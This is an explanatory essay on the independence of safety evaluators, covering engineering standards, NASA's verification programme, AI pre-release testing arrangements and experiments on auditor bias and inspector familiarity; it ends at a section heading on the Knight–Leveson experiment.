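# Independence in safety evaluation: conflicts of interest, information barriers and the separation of attackers from builders

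## What does it mean for a safety evaluator to be independent?

A safety evaluator is independent when it is free from the interests, assumptions and control of whoever built the system it judges. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine and spaceflight have relied on independent evaluation for decades, and governments and AI companies have more recently begun to apply it to the most capable AI systems. People who depend on these judgements can seldom check a reactor or a language model themselves, but they can, to some extent, check the evaluator's relationship with the builder.

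Suppose an engineer works at a firm that writes braking software for trains, and attends every design meeting for eighteen months. In the fourth month, the team decides that two speed sensors will never fail at the same moment, so it drops a backup check. She hears the argument and finds it reasonable. When the software is ready, her manager asks her to certify that it is safe. She knows the system far better than anyone outside the firm. But to certify it, she would have to judge a decision she accepted at the time, her colleagues are waiting for the certificate, and the manager who wants it sets her pay. She may still get the answer right, but a passenger can't tell whether she has.

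### Evaluators, builders and conflicts of interest

The engineer's firm is the builder (in AI, usually called the developer), the person or organisation that designs and makes the system. The engineer is the evaluator, who judges whether the system, or the builder's claims about it, meets a safety standard. An attacker, or red team, is an evaluator with the narrower task of making the system or its safeguards fail as an adversary would. A conflict of interest is an interest or loyalty that gives an evaluator a reason to reach one finding rather than another. It arises from her position and exists whether or not she ever distorts a result.

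AI companies face the same problem when they test their own products. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a company has a structural conflict of interest if it competes on capability and speed while deciding when its own systems are too risky to release. One result, they say, is pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for outside evaluation.

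Standards bodies classify evaluations by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, the builder examines its own product, as the train engineer does. In a second-party evaluation, the examiner is a customer or someone else with an interest in using the product, such as the railway that will run the trains. A third-party evaluator is independent of the builder and has no interest in using the product. A certification company normally still counts as a third party even if the builder chose it and pays its fee.

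The international code of ethics for financial auditors draws a different distinction, between independence of mind and independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind if she reaches her conclusion unaffected by influences that would compromise her professional judgement. She has independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would have no reason to think her judgement was compromised. The train engineer may have independence of mind but plainly lacks independence in appearance. Most rules deal with appearance, since outsiders can observe a salary or a reporting line but not a state of mind. These rules can miss a lot, because a consultant with no financial tie to the builder may still have absorbed its assumptions through informal contact with its staff.

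### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have defined independence in some detail, under the name of independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification checks that software matches its specification, and validation checks that it does its job in use. The main standard is IEEE 1012. An annex to the edition published by IEEE (2005) divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts; IEEE (2025) is a newer edition. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's flight software, makes the same division.

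Technical independence means that the evaluators must have had no part in development and must form their view of the problem without the developers' influence. They should also have their own tools. Where that is impractical, as with a compiler or a large simulator, the National Academies recommend that the evaluators test the shared tool separately, because a fault in it could hide the same error from both teams.

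Managerial independence means that the evaluators answer to an organisation outside development and programme management. They choose which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow and which problems to pursue. IEEE also requires them to report findings to the developers and programme management at the same time, without the developers' prior approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the evaluation budget, so that nobody can end an unwelcome inquiry by diverting its funding.

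An evaluator can have one of these kinds of independence and lack another. When the National Academies looked at the Shuttle programme, the safety and quality office at Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the programme. But part of its money for this work came from the programme, so it was not financially independent. Intermetrics, a contractor that checked the flight software, was a separate company with its own staff. But it reported to NASA at the same level as the contractors who wrote the software, and it concentrated on the ascent and descent phases, examining other parts only after the programme had identified them as pressing. Its engineers could make their own judgements about the code they checked, but they had much less say over which code to check.

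IEEE grades five common arrangements against the three parts:

- Classical IV&V, by a separate organisation, has rigorous independence throughout. The National Academies give the example of the US Navy's Trident submarines, for which one naval laboratory developed software and another checked it.
- In modified IV&V the evaluators report to the lead contractor that also manages development, and their managerial independence becomes conditional.
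- Integrated IV&V brings in an outside organisation, with its own management and budget, to work side by side with the developers. Its technical independence is conditional.
- Internal IV&V, by a separate team within the developer, is conditional on all three counts.
- Embedded V&V gets the lowest grade on all three. The evaluators are the developer's own staff and attend the same reviews as the design team, which is roughly the train engineer's position.

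The word "embedded" has taken on another meaning in AI, where an embedded evaluator works inside the builder's organisation but for an outside employer. This arrangement is closer to what IEEE calls "integrated".

The grades record a committee's judgement, and the two documents do not quite agree on the modified form. IEEE rates the form's financial independence as rigorous because the lead contractor sets aside a separate budget for evaluation. The National Academies observed that evaluators and developers took direction and funding from the same organisation, and gave this as a reason the arrangement was not fully independent. The more sceptical reading seems safer, because an organisation that sets a budget aside can usually cut it too.

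### Control over information and publication

The three-part scheme comes from settings where a powerful customer, such as a navy or a space agency, commissions the evaluation and can insist that the supplier open its files. Evaluators of AI systems often have no such customer, so two further kinds of independence have become prominent. One is control over information, meaning that the evaluator can obtain what it needs and keep its methods from the builder. The other is control over publication, meaning that the evaluator can tell outsiders what it found.

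A state evaluator can have strong financial and managerial independence from an AI company and still depend on it for most of what it sees. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is a government body with no product to sell. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that third-party evaluators are legitimate partly because they lack conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. For good testing, the institute wants a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. It also wants enough time before release, and regular technical discussions with the company's own testers before and during the work. Without legal powers, an evaluator gets these things only if the company agrees.

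Companies have reasons to limit what evaluators see. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be a serious loss and possibly a danger to others. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, holds that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and weights. But the builder normally decides what that minimum is. Information can also leak from evaluator to builder, so the AI Security Institute seeks guarantees that companies will not log its test sessions, and avoids revealing its full methodology to them.

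The Frontier Model Forum emphasizes methodological independence, meaning that assessors choose their own methods. This is close to technical independence. The forum also lets a company's internal assessors take part in such work if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the main tests. A company could meet that description with staff whose salaries, access and right to publish it still controlled.

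A separate question is whether the findings will be published. Under IEEE's rule, an evaluator can report to programme management without the developers' permission, and programme management, as the buyer or the buyer's agent, has reason to act on bad news. When an AI company commissions a test of its own model, the report may reach nobody outside the company unless someone publishes it. Brundage and colleagues write that companies usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Readers of public documents often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Full publication is not always the remedy, because a report on how to defeat a safeguard also shows attackers how to do it. Brundage and colleagues suggest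 giving the public summaries or redacted versions, and giving the full text to boards, executives and in some cases regulators.

### How safety standards match independence to danger

Complete independence takes money and time, and most safety standards require more independence as the consequences of failure grow. IEEE associates the classical form with the highest of its four integrity levels, where an error could kill people, cause the loss of a mission or do great social or financial damage. It considers the modified form suitable for the next level down.

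IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines independence in terms of organisational distance. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which has the strictest reliability requirements. The level determines how independent the person or body assessing the system's functional safety must be. SIL 1 requires only an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide by a maker of industrial control systems, reproduces the table of these requirements from the 2010 edition. According to the table's legend, where there are two options, the more distant one may be more appropriate, depending on circumstances. Under the standard, these circumstances include a novel or complex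 design and a lack of experience with similar designs.

An "independent organisation" does not have to be another company. Omron, another maker of control equipment, cites a note to the standard that allows a firm to use an internal body if its management and other resources are separate from those of the people responsible for development. A small firm, by contrast, may have to hire from outside even to meet the requirement for an independent person.

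ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has four grades of independence, from I0 to I3. At I0 the standard recommends a check but doesn't require it, and any check the firm does carry out must be done by someone other than the author of the work. I1 requires the check, again by someone other than the author. I2 requires someone from outside the team who does not report to the same direct superior. At I3 the checker must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The standard ranks hazards from A to D, with D the most serious. For the final functional safety assessment, it sets the grade at I0 for level B, I2 for level C and I3 for level D.

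DO-178C, which governs software in civil aircraft, assigns software to a level from A to E according to what a failure would do to the aircraft. It then lists the objectives that the developer must satisfy, marking some of them "with independence". Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26 objectives, two of them with independence. For verification, independence means that someone other than the developer of an item checks it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. This is a modest requirement, since a colleague on the same team could meet it. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to make sure that the developer corrects a fault.

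An evaluator employed by the builder can qualify under all three standards, at least in some circumstances, even at the top level. The standards mainly address technical and managerial independence, with some attention to resources, and give evaluators no general right to publish. This matters less in aviation because a government regulator oversees the process and must approve the aircraft. A field that adopted the grades without a regulator would lack that check.

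### NASA's independent verification programme

NASA's permanent programme for independent evaluation grew out of the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), NASA set up a safety office at headquarters after the presidential commission on the accident reported in 1986. Two years later, the National Research Council learned that the company that had developed the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The council recommended moving that responsibility to entities outside both the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle.

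NASA dates the resulting programme to 1993 and houses it in Fairmont, West Virginia. It belongs administratively to Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland but receives functional guidance from the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, the present name of the headquarters safety office. According to a NASA history (2014), the programme began under that office, moved to Ames Research Center in 1996 and passed to Goddard in 2000. Goddard also develops spacecraft, so when the programme reviews a Goddard mission, its administrative parent has an interest in the result. Separate guidance from headquarters only partly offsets this.

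The IV&V programme has its own budget within NASA's appropriation. According to the same history, NASA moved the funding to corporate overhead in 2003, so the agency as a whole pays for it rather than the project under review. Projects also don't decide whether they are reviewed. The Office of the Chief Engineer selects those with the greatest likelihood of failure and the worst potential consequences, and an advisory board recommends to the chief of safety and mission assurance which to fund. NASA's engineering requirement *SWE-141* obliges programme managers to ensure IV&V for every project in NASA's top category and for some in the category below. NASA acknowledges in its guidance that some projects may try to reduce IV&V to save time or money, and the chief of safety and mission assurance weighs the case for any such change.

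A shortage of money has been harder to guard against than interference, since control over a budget does not make it large enough. In fiscal year 2013 the programme spent $37.5 million, of which $25.2 million went on evaluation and the rest on buildings and operations. In fiscal year 2014 NASA identified 17 projects for IV&V and could fund 13. The other four went without IV&V and had to accept the risk to their software or find other ways to reduce it. The NASA Office of Inspector General traced part of the shortage to the upkeep of a building that NASA did not own, including $993,000 in 2010 to replace its roof.

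### Access and distance

There is also a reasonable argument for keeping evaluators close to developers. Air Force representatives told the National Academies' committee that the farther evaluators were from day-to-day development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. The committee itself judged that the work's greatest value came from constant interaction between the two teams. These views rest on practitioners' experience rather than a measured comparison, but the reasoning is easy to follow. An evaluator who attends the meeting in month four learns that the backup check has been dropped while it is still easy to restore, whereas an outsider who receives the finished braking software may never learn that the designers considered one.

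Working closely with developers can compromise an evaluator's judgment. The National Academies warn that internal teams face peer pressure over the timely reporting of results, and that embedded staff risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". IEEE identifies another problem, which affects even evaluators who resist social pressure. Evaluators who share the developers' assumptions and environment tend to overlook the same errors that the developers missed because of them.

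Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem in AI. Companies know their systems well but lack credibility when they vouch for them, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. The central difficulty in designing an independent evaluation is that the close contact that lets evaluators find faults also exposes them to the builder's influence. The integrated form is one attempt at a compromise, in which evaluators work alongside the developers but have a separate employer and budget. Industries with resident inspectors have tried something similar. This arrangement protects evaluators' pay and chain of command better than it protects their assumptions, and IEEE rates it lower on that point.

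The ratings below compare four common arrangements. They are rough judgements about the usual case, and a contract or statute could change many of them. "Information" means the power to obtain evidence without the builder's consent, so a team that sees a great deal, but only with the builder's permission, still rates low.

| Evaluator | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Information | Publication |
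|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test team | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak, despite wide access | Weak |
| Contracted pre-release tester | Strong | Partial: the contract limits scope and timing | Weak if the builder pays | Weak | Weak to partial, depending on the contract |
| Embedded evaluator from an outside body | Partial: shares the builder's working environment | Strong if the outside body directs the work | Depends on who funds the outside body | Weak to partial: wide access, by agreement | Depends on the agreement |
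| Government inspector | Strong, less so after long residence on site | Strong | Strong if public money pays | Strong with legal powers, weak without | Partial: the state decides, within secrecy rules |

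## Do evaluators judge more leniently when the examined party pays them?

A fee from the builder gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient. Researchers have tested whether evaluators act on it in experiments with pollution auditors, forensic psychologists and accountants. In each group, judgements shifted towards the hiring party, whether the hiring was real, believed or imagined. The size of the shift varied widely, and money was only part of the cause.

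### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct evidence, from a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study would normally choose and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

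The scheme had strict rules on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

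The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" might happen but not where or when.
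- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning their auditors, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

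Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of the sampled plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Some disagreement is normal because emissions vary from day to day, but that variation does not explain why 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The researchers concluded that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

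Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. It did not end false reporting, and auditors still placed 39 percent of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they too reported more violations at plants under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement.

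The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the new scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped extreme values.

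The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so they cannot tell how much central payment, or any other single change, contributed. There is slightly more evidence about the accuracy bonuses, which came a year later. Reported pollution in the new scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, just as the bonuses began. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

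The parts would probably also work badly alone. If a central fund pays but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. The experiment therefore supports changing who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the readings together, and gives much less support to only routing the builder's fee through a third party.

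The regulator later adopted part of the package. Software has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers who ran the experiment belong. Plants still pay, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose their auditor. India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the environment ministry issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Such arrangements were rare when the experiment ended, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

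### Experts who believe they are working for one side

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but experts can also favour a client while trying to be accurate. Researchers call this bias adversarial allegiance when it favours the side that hired the expert in a court case. Forensic psychology is a good field for studying it because both sides hire experts to assess the same person.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They deceived some into believing they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the team recruited experienced practitioners by offering a two-day workshop on the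 relevant tests in exchange for paid consulting work. Each expert scored four real cases on two widely used instruments for estimating how dangerous an offender is.

*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was much larger on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgement. In a real trial, a lawyer can choose an expert who already favours their side, which could produce the same pattern even if being hired had no effect. That can't explain this result, because the researchers decided which side each expert would think they were working for. In real trials, the effects of selection and of being hired probably add together.

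Accountants show a similar but smaller bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four firm five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and the investor's auditors 21 percent. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

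An eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had no real client and no fee at stake, and had only read a sentence or two in a questionnaire about who had hired them. They also had reasons to be careful, because they had recently joined the firm from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down over an obstruction-of-justice case, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

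To study the effect of money more closely, the same researchers ran an experiment with 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, and each had an agent. The agents advised their own side and gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if this estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, although an impartial answer would have paid better.

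Some of the agents received a flat fee, some were paid according to how well their side did in the negotiation, and some could hope for future business from the person they advised. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. With 56 agents divided among six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that the form of payment is harmless. But agents on a flat fee favoured their side even though they gained nothing by doing so. In a further experiment, in which every agent received a flat fee, the private estimates were again higher for sellers' agents ($16.5 million) than for buyers' agents ($11.3 million).

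The agents may not have believed their private estimates and may only have been trying to be consistent with the advice they had already given. Moore and colleagues accept that this could have played a part, but reply that working professionals probably feel the same pressure more strongly, and that people often change their beliefs to match positions they have taken in public.

### Deliberate favour and unconscious bias

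The experiments point to two kinds of leniency. In deliberate favour, an evaluator knows what the evidence supports but reports something else, as a Gujarat auditor did when he wrote down a reading he had never taken. Unconscious bias leads an evaluator to misjudge what the evidence supports and honestly report a wrong opinion.

Moore and colleagues suggest that unconscious bias works partly through memory. Someone who has argued for a position recalls the arguments for it more easily and then gives them more weight when she tries to be neutral. Financial auditors may be especially prone to this bias because they rarely produce a valuation from scratch. The client proposes one, and the auditor decides whether it is acceptable.

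The volunteers in the negotiation experiment knew their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private estimates by about $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the follow-up, 57 percent of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent of agents were that close. People who misjudge their own bias this badly cannot correct for it, even when they want to.

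Warnings and professional ethics are of limited use against unconscious bias. A rule against favouring clients can deter an auditor from inventing a number, especially if a penalty backs it up, but an evaluator with an unconscious bias thinks she is already following the rule. The codes of ethics in forensic psychology tell experts to be objective, yet the experts in the allegiance experiment scored the files differently depending on which side had hired them. In Medical Xpress' *Forensic experts may be biased by the side that retains them* (2013), Murrie described them as "less objective than they thought". In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing.

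None of these experiments compared evaluators with and without ethics training, so they don't prove that training has no effect on unconscious bias. But the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who relies on training to reduce that bias.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate the conflict. The Gujarat results suggest that back-checks are a less drastic remedy for some kinds of work. A back-check compares the auditor's reading with a fresh sample, so it exposes an error whatever the auditor's motive. The forensic results also suggest that evaluators have less room for bias when the method leaves less to their judgement. These remedies are hardest to apply to questions such as whether a novel design is safe enough, because a second sample cannot settle them.

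### Why disclosure is a weak remedy

Disclosure is the usual response to a conflict of interest, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it. It is cheap and leaves the commercial relationship unchanged. Its supporters expect readers who know who paid for a judgement to take that into account.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look, with help from advisers who could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and some of the volunteers they advised knew this. Those volunteers did not discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about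 the conflict. Disclosure could therefore make people's estimates worse.

The researchers propose two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser may feel morally licensed to exaggerate more because the listener has been warned. She may also exaggerate more to make up for how much she expects the listener to discount her advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure could backfire.

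*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes a divided literature in which some studies suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the perverse effects of disclosure. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the original paper, so he is hardly neutral. Still, his objection applies with some force to safety evaluation, where a biased evaluator may be sincere and the reader will see no obvious lie to discount.

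Even a reader who takes a disclosure seriously has no good way to decide how far to discount the findings. The accountants' approval rates differed by eight percentage points according to who had supposedly hired them, while the auditors in Gujarat misreported more than a quarter of their readings. A reader who knows only that the builder paid for a report can't tell which of these cases it more closely resembles. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator with the power to repeat the tests, because it helps in deciding which reports to check.

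### Reputation and legal liability

Defenders of paid evaluation reply that an evaluator has more to lose than one client's fee. If her approvals turn out to be worthless, other clients will stop paying for them and people who relied on them may sue. The laboratory experiments leave out these risks. Moore and colleagues say the absence of any punishment for fraud is perhaps the most serious limitation of their studies, and they cite researchers who think the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep auditors honest. They doubt this themselves, because a client's displeasure is immediate and certain while a lawsuit is distant and may never come, so it would be a coincidence if the two pressures cancelled out.

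Competition can give evaluators more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, but only if the paying client wants an accurate answer. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concludes that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Those clients relied on the advice themselves, but a builder that pays for a safety evaluation may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one. Evaluators who compete for its business will then compete partly on leniency. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work.

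Reputation had some value even in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some auditors there performed well, although the general standard was poor. These auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients incurred fewer costly penalties. This is only partly reassuring, because Duflo and colleagues suggest that the better auditors survived by using their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator's attention.

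Reputation and liability should work best when people discover errors quickly and can trace them to the evaluator. If a surveyor hired by the seller of a house approves a roof that leaks in the first winter, the buyer knows whom to blame. The surveyor also has many other customers and little reason to risk her reputation for one of them.

Rare disasters discipline evaluators much less. Suppose a lenient evaluator approves ten systems, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster in any year, and a strict evaluator approves ten systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the risks are independent, the lenient evaluator has about a 61 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster (0.995 to the power of 100), and the strict one has about a 90 percent chance. A customer who sees a clean ten-year record therefore learns rather little about which evaluator she has, even though one approves systems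 that are five times as dangerous. Liability is also limited, since a court can't recover more from an evaluator than the evaluator and its insurers can pay.

If outsiders cannot see the test results, they cannot tell after an accident whether the evaluator missed the fault, lacked the access to find it, or reported it to a builder that took no action. Gujarat's rules had always threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certification, but the threat had little effect while nobody was repeating the auditors' measurements.

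An evaluator with one dominant client may also gain more from keeping that client than from protecting its reputation. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A firm that specialises in testing frontier AI models has few possible clients, so it could easily end up in a similar position.

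Duflo and colleagues take recent American history as evidence that even a very concentrated market of evaluators does not keep reports reliable without a regulator overseeing it. Having only a few evaluators might still help, because each would have a valuable reputation to protect.

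## Does watching a system being built make an evaluator a worse judge of it?

An evaluator who takes no money from the builder can still lose her independence by spending time with its staff. She may come to like them and find it harder to report bad news about their work, or adopt their assumptions and miss the same faults they do. The train engineer faced both problems, because her colleagues were waiting for the certificate and she had accepted the argument for dropping the backup check. Replacing her would fix the first problem more surely than the second, because a newcomer with no friends on the team may still have learned the same assumptions at university.

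Field studies find that inspectors who return to a site tend to report fewer problems there, but the reason is much less clear. Research on financial auditors, however, suggests that they are often least reliable when a client is new to them.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

Many large companies hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on child labour, working hours, wages and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times and found that teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

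Factories tend to improve from one audit to the next, which could make a returning auditor look lenient when she is only recording progress. The researchers therefore controlled for how many audits each factory had already had. Managers at the auditing firm also said they assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, none of which should depend on how many violations a factory had.

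Experience of the particular factory seems to have made teams slightly worse at auditing it. The effect is half the size of the difference associated with who paid for the audit, and about as large as the difference associated with two extra training courses for the team's best-trained member. General auditing experience seems to have helped. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, although each additional year added less.

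A low count of violations may reflect a lenient auditor or a well-run factory, so Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, looked at product recalls after inspections. They studied 4,767 US government inspections of medical-device plants between 2000 and 2006, along with 2,863 recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall rate was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third. Inspection results also predicted future recalls less reliably as the investigator's experience of the plant grew. The 57 percent figure is less certain because there were only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

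Siemsen told Today's Medical Developments that familiarity between managers and a returning investigator may let a plant relax its standards. Another possibility is that the agency keeps sending the same investigator to troublesome plants. The study's online appendix gives some reason to doubt this, since neither a plant's previous inspection result nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator had inspected it.

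The appendix also separates return visits by who made the previous inspection. Each return was associated with a recall rate about 22 percent higher when the same investigator had made the previous inspection, and about 40 percent lower when someone else had. The comparison is exploratory, and only 423 of the 1,570 repeat visits followed an inspection by someone else. But an investigator who returns after a colleague's visit still knows the plant, so the result suggests that unbroken contact does more harm than knowledge of the site. This supports rotation, particularly rotation that lets investigators return.

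Neither study shows that inspectors were lenient towards people they had come to like. Short and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism, but suggest that returning auditors may form cosy relationships with managers or may keep looking where they looked last time. In the medical-device data, investigators who knew a plant well were about as likely as newcomers to give it the most serious of the three possible inspection outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with growing leniency.

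Restaurant inspections in Florida provide the best evidence about the cause. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) report that from 2003 to 2010, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before. They ruled out regulatory capture, in which an inspector comes to serve the interests of those she inspects, as an explanation. Restaurants seem to have learned what their usual inspector cared about and fixed those things first. Inspectors also seem to have paid closer attention on a first visit. In the 2014 version of the paper, Jin and Lee estimate that, after allowing for differences in strictness, a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, and they attribute this gap mainly to attention. An inspector can therefore become less effective at a site without becoming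 loyal to the people who run it.

### New auditors and unfamiliar clients

Accounting researchers have studied familiarity through tenure, the number of years an audit firm has served a client. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found lower-quality reports in the audit firm's second and third years with a client than in years four to eight, and no decline at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years, and found no evidence that long tenure made it more likely.

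One plausible explanation is that auditors need time to learn a business, and until then they have to rely on the client's account of it. Another is that new auditors may get riskier clients, since companies sometimes change auditors because they are in trouble or because the old auditor was about to object. These studies did not assign auditors at random, so they cannot fully separate the two explanations.

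The accounting results are compatible with the inspection results, partly because the two sets of studies measure different things. Short and colleagues and Ball and colleagues tracked individuals, while most of the tenure research tracks firms. An audit firm can keep a client and its files for fifteen years while changing the people who do the work. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) studied the individual partners in charge of Australian audits and found that those who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that the company might not survive. They also found some evidence that these partners' clients more often narrowly beat earnings benchmarks, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. A second measure, based on unusual accruals, showed no link with long tenure.

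Inspectors and auditors also differ in how much they have to learn. A blocked fire exit looks much the same in every factory, so an experienced inspector can get to know a new factory quickly. A multinational bank's accounts are specific to that bank, and an auditor may still be learning about them in her third year. A frontier AI system is probably more like the bank. If so, replacing its evaluators every few months would lose a good deal of understanding and might gain little independence.

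### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Software engineers study shared assumptions by giving several people the same problem and checking whether they make the same mistakes. This works better than studying inspection records, which don't show what an inspector assumed.

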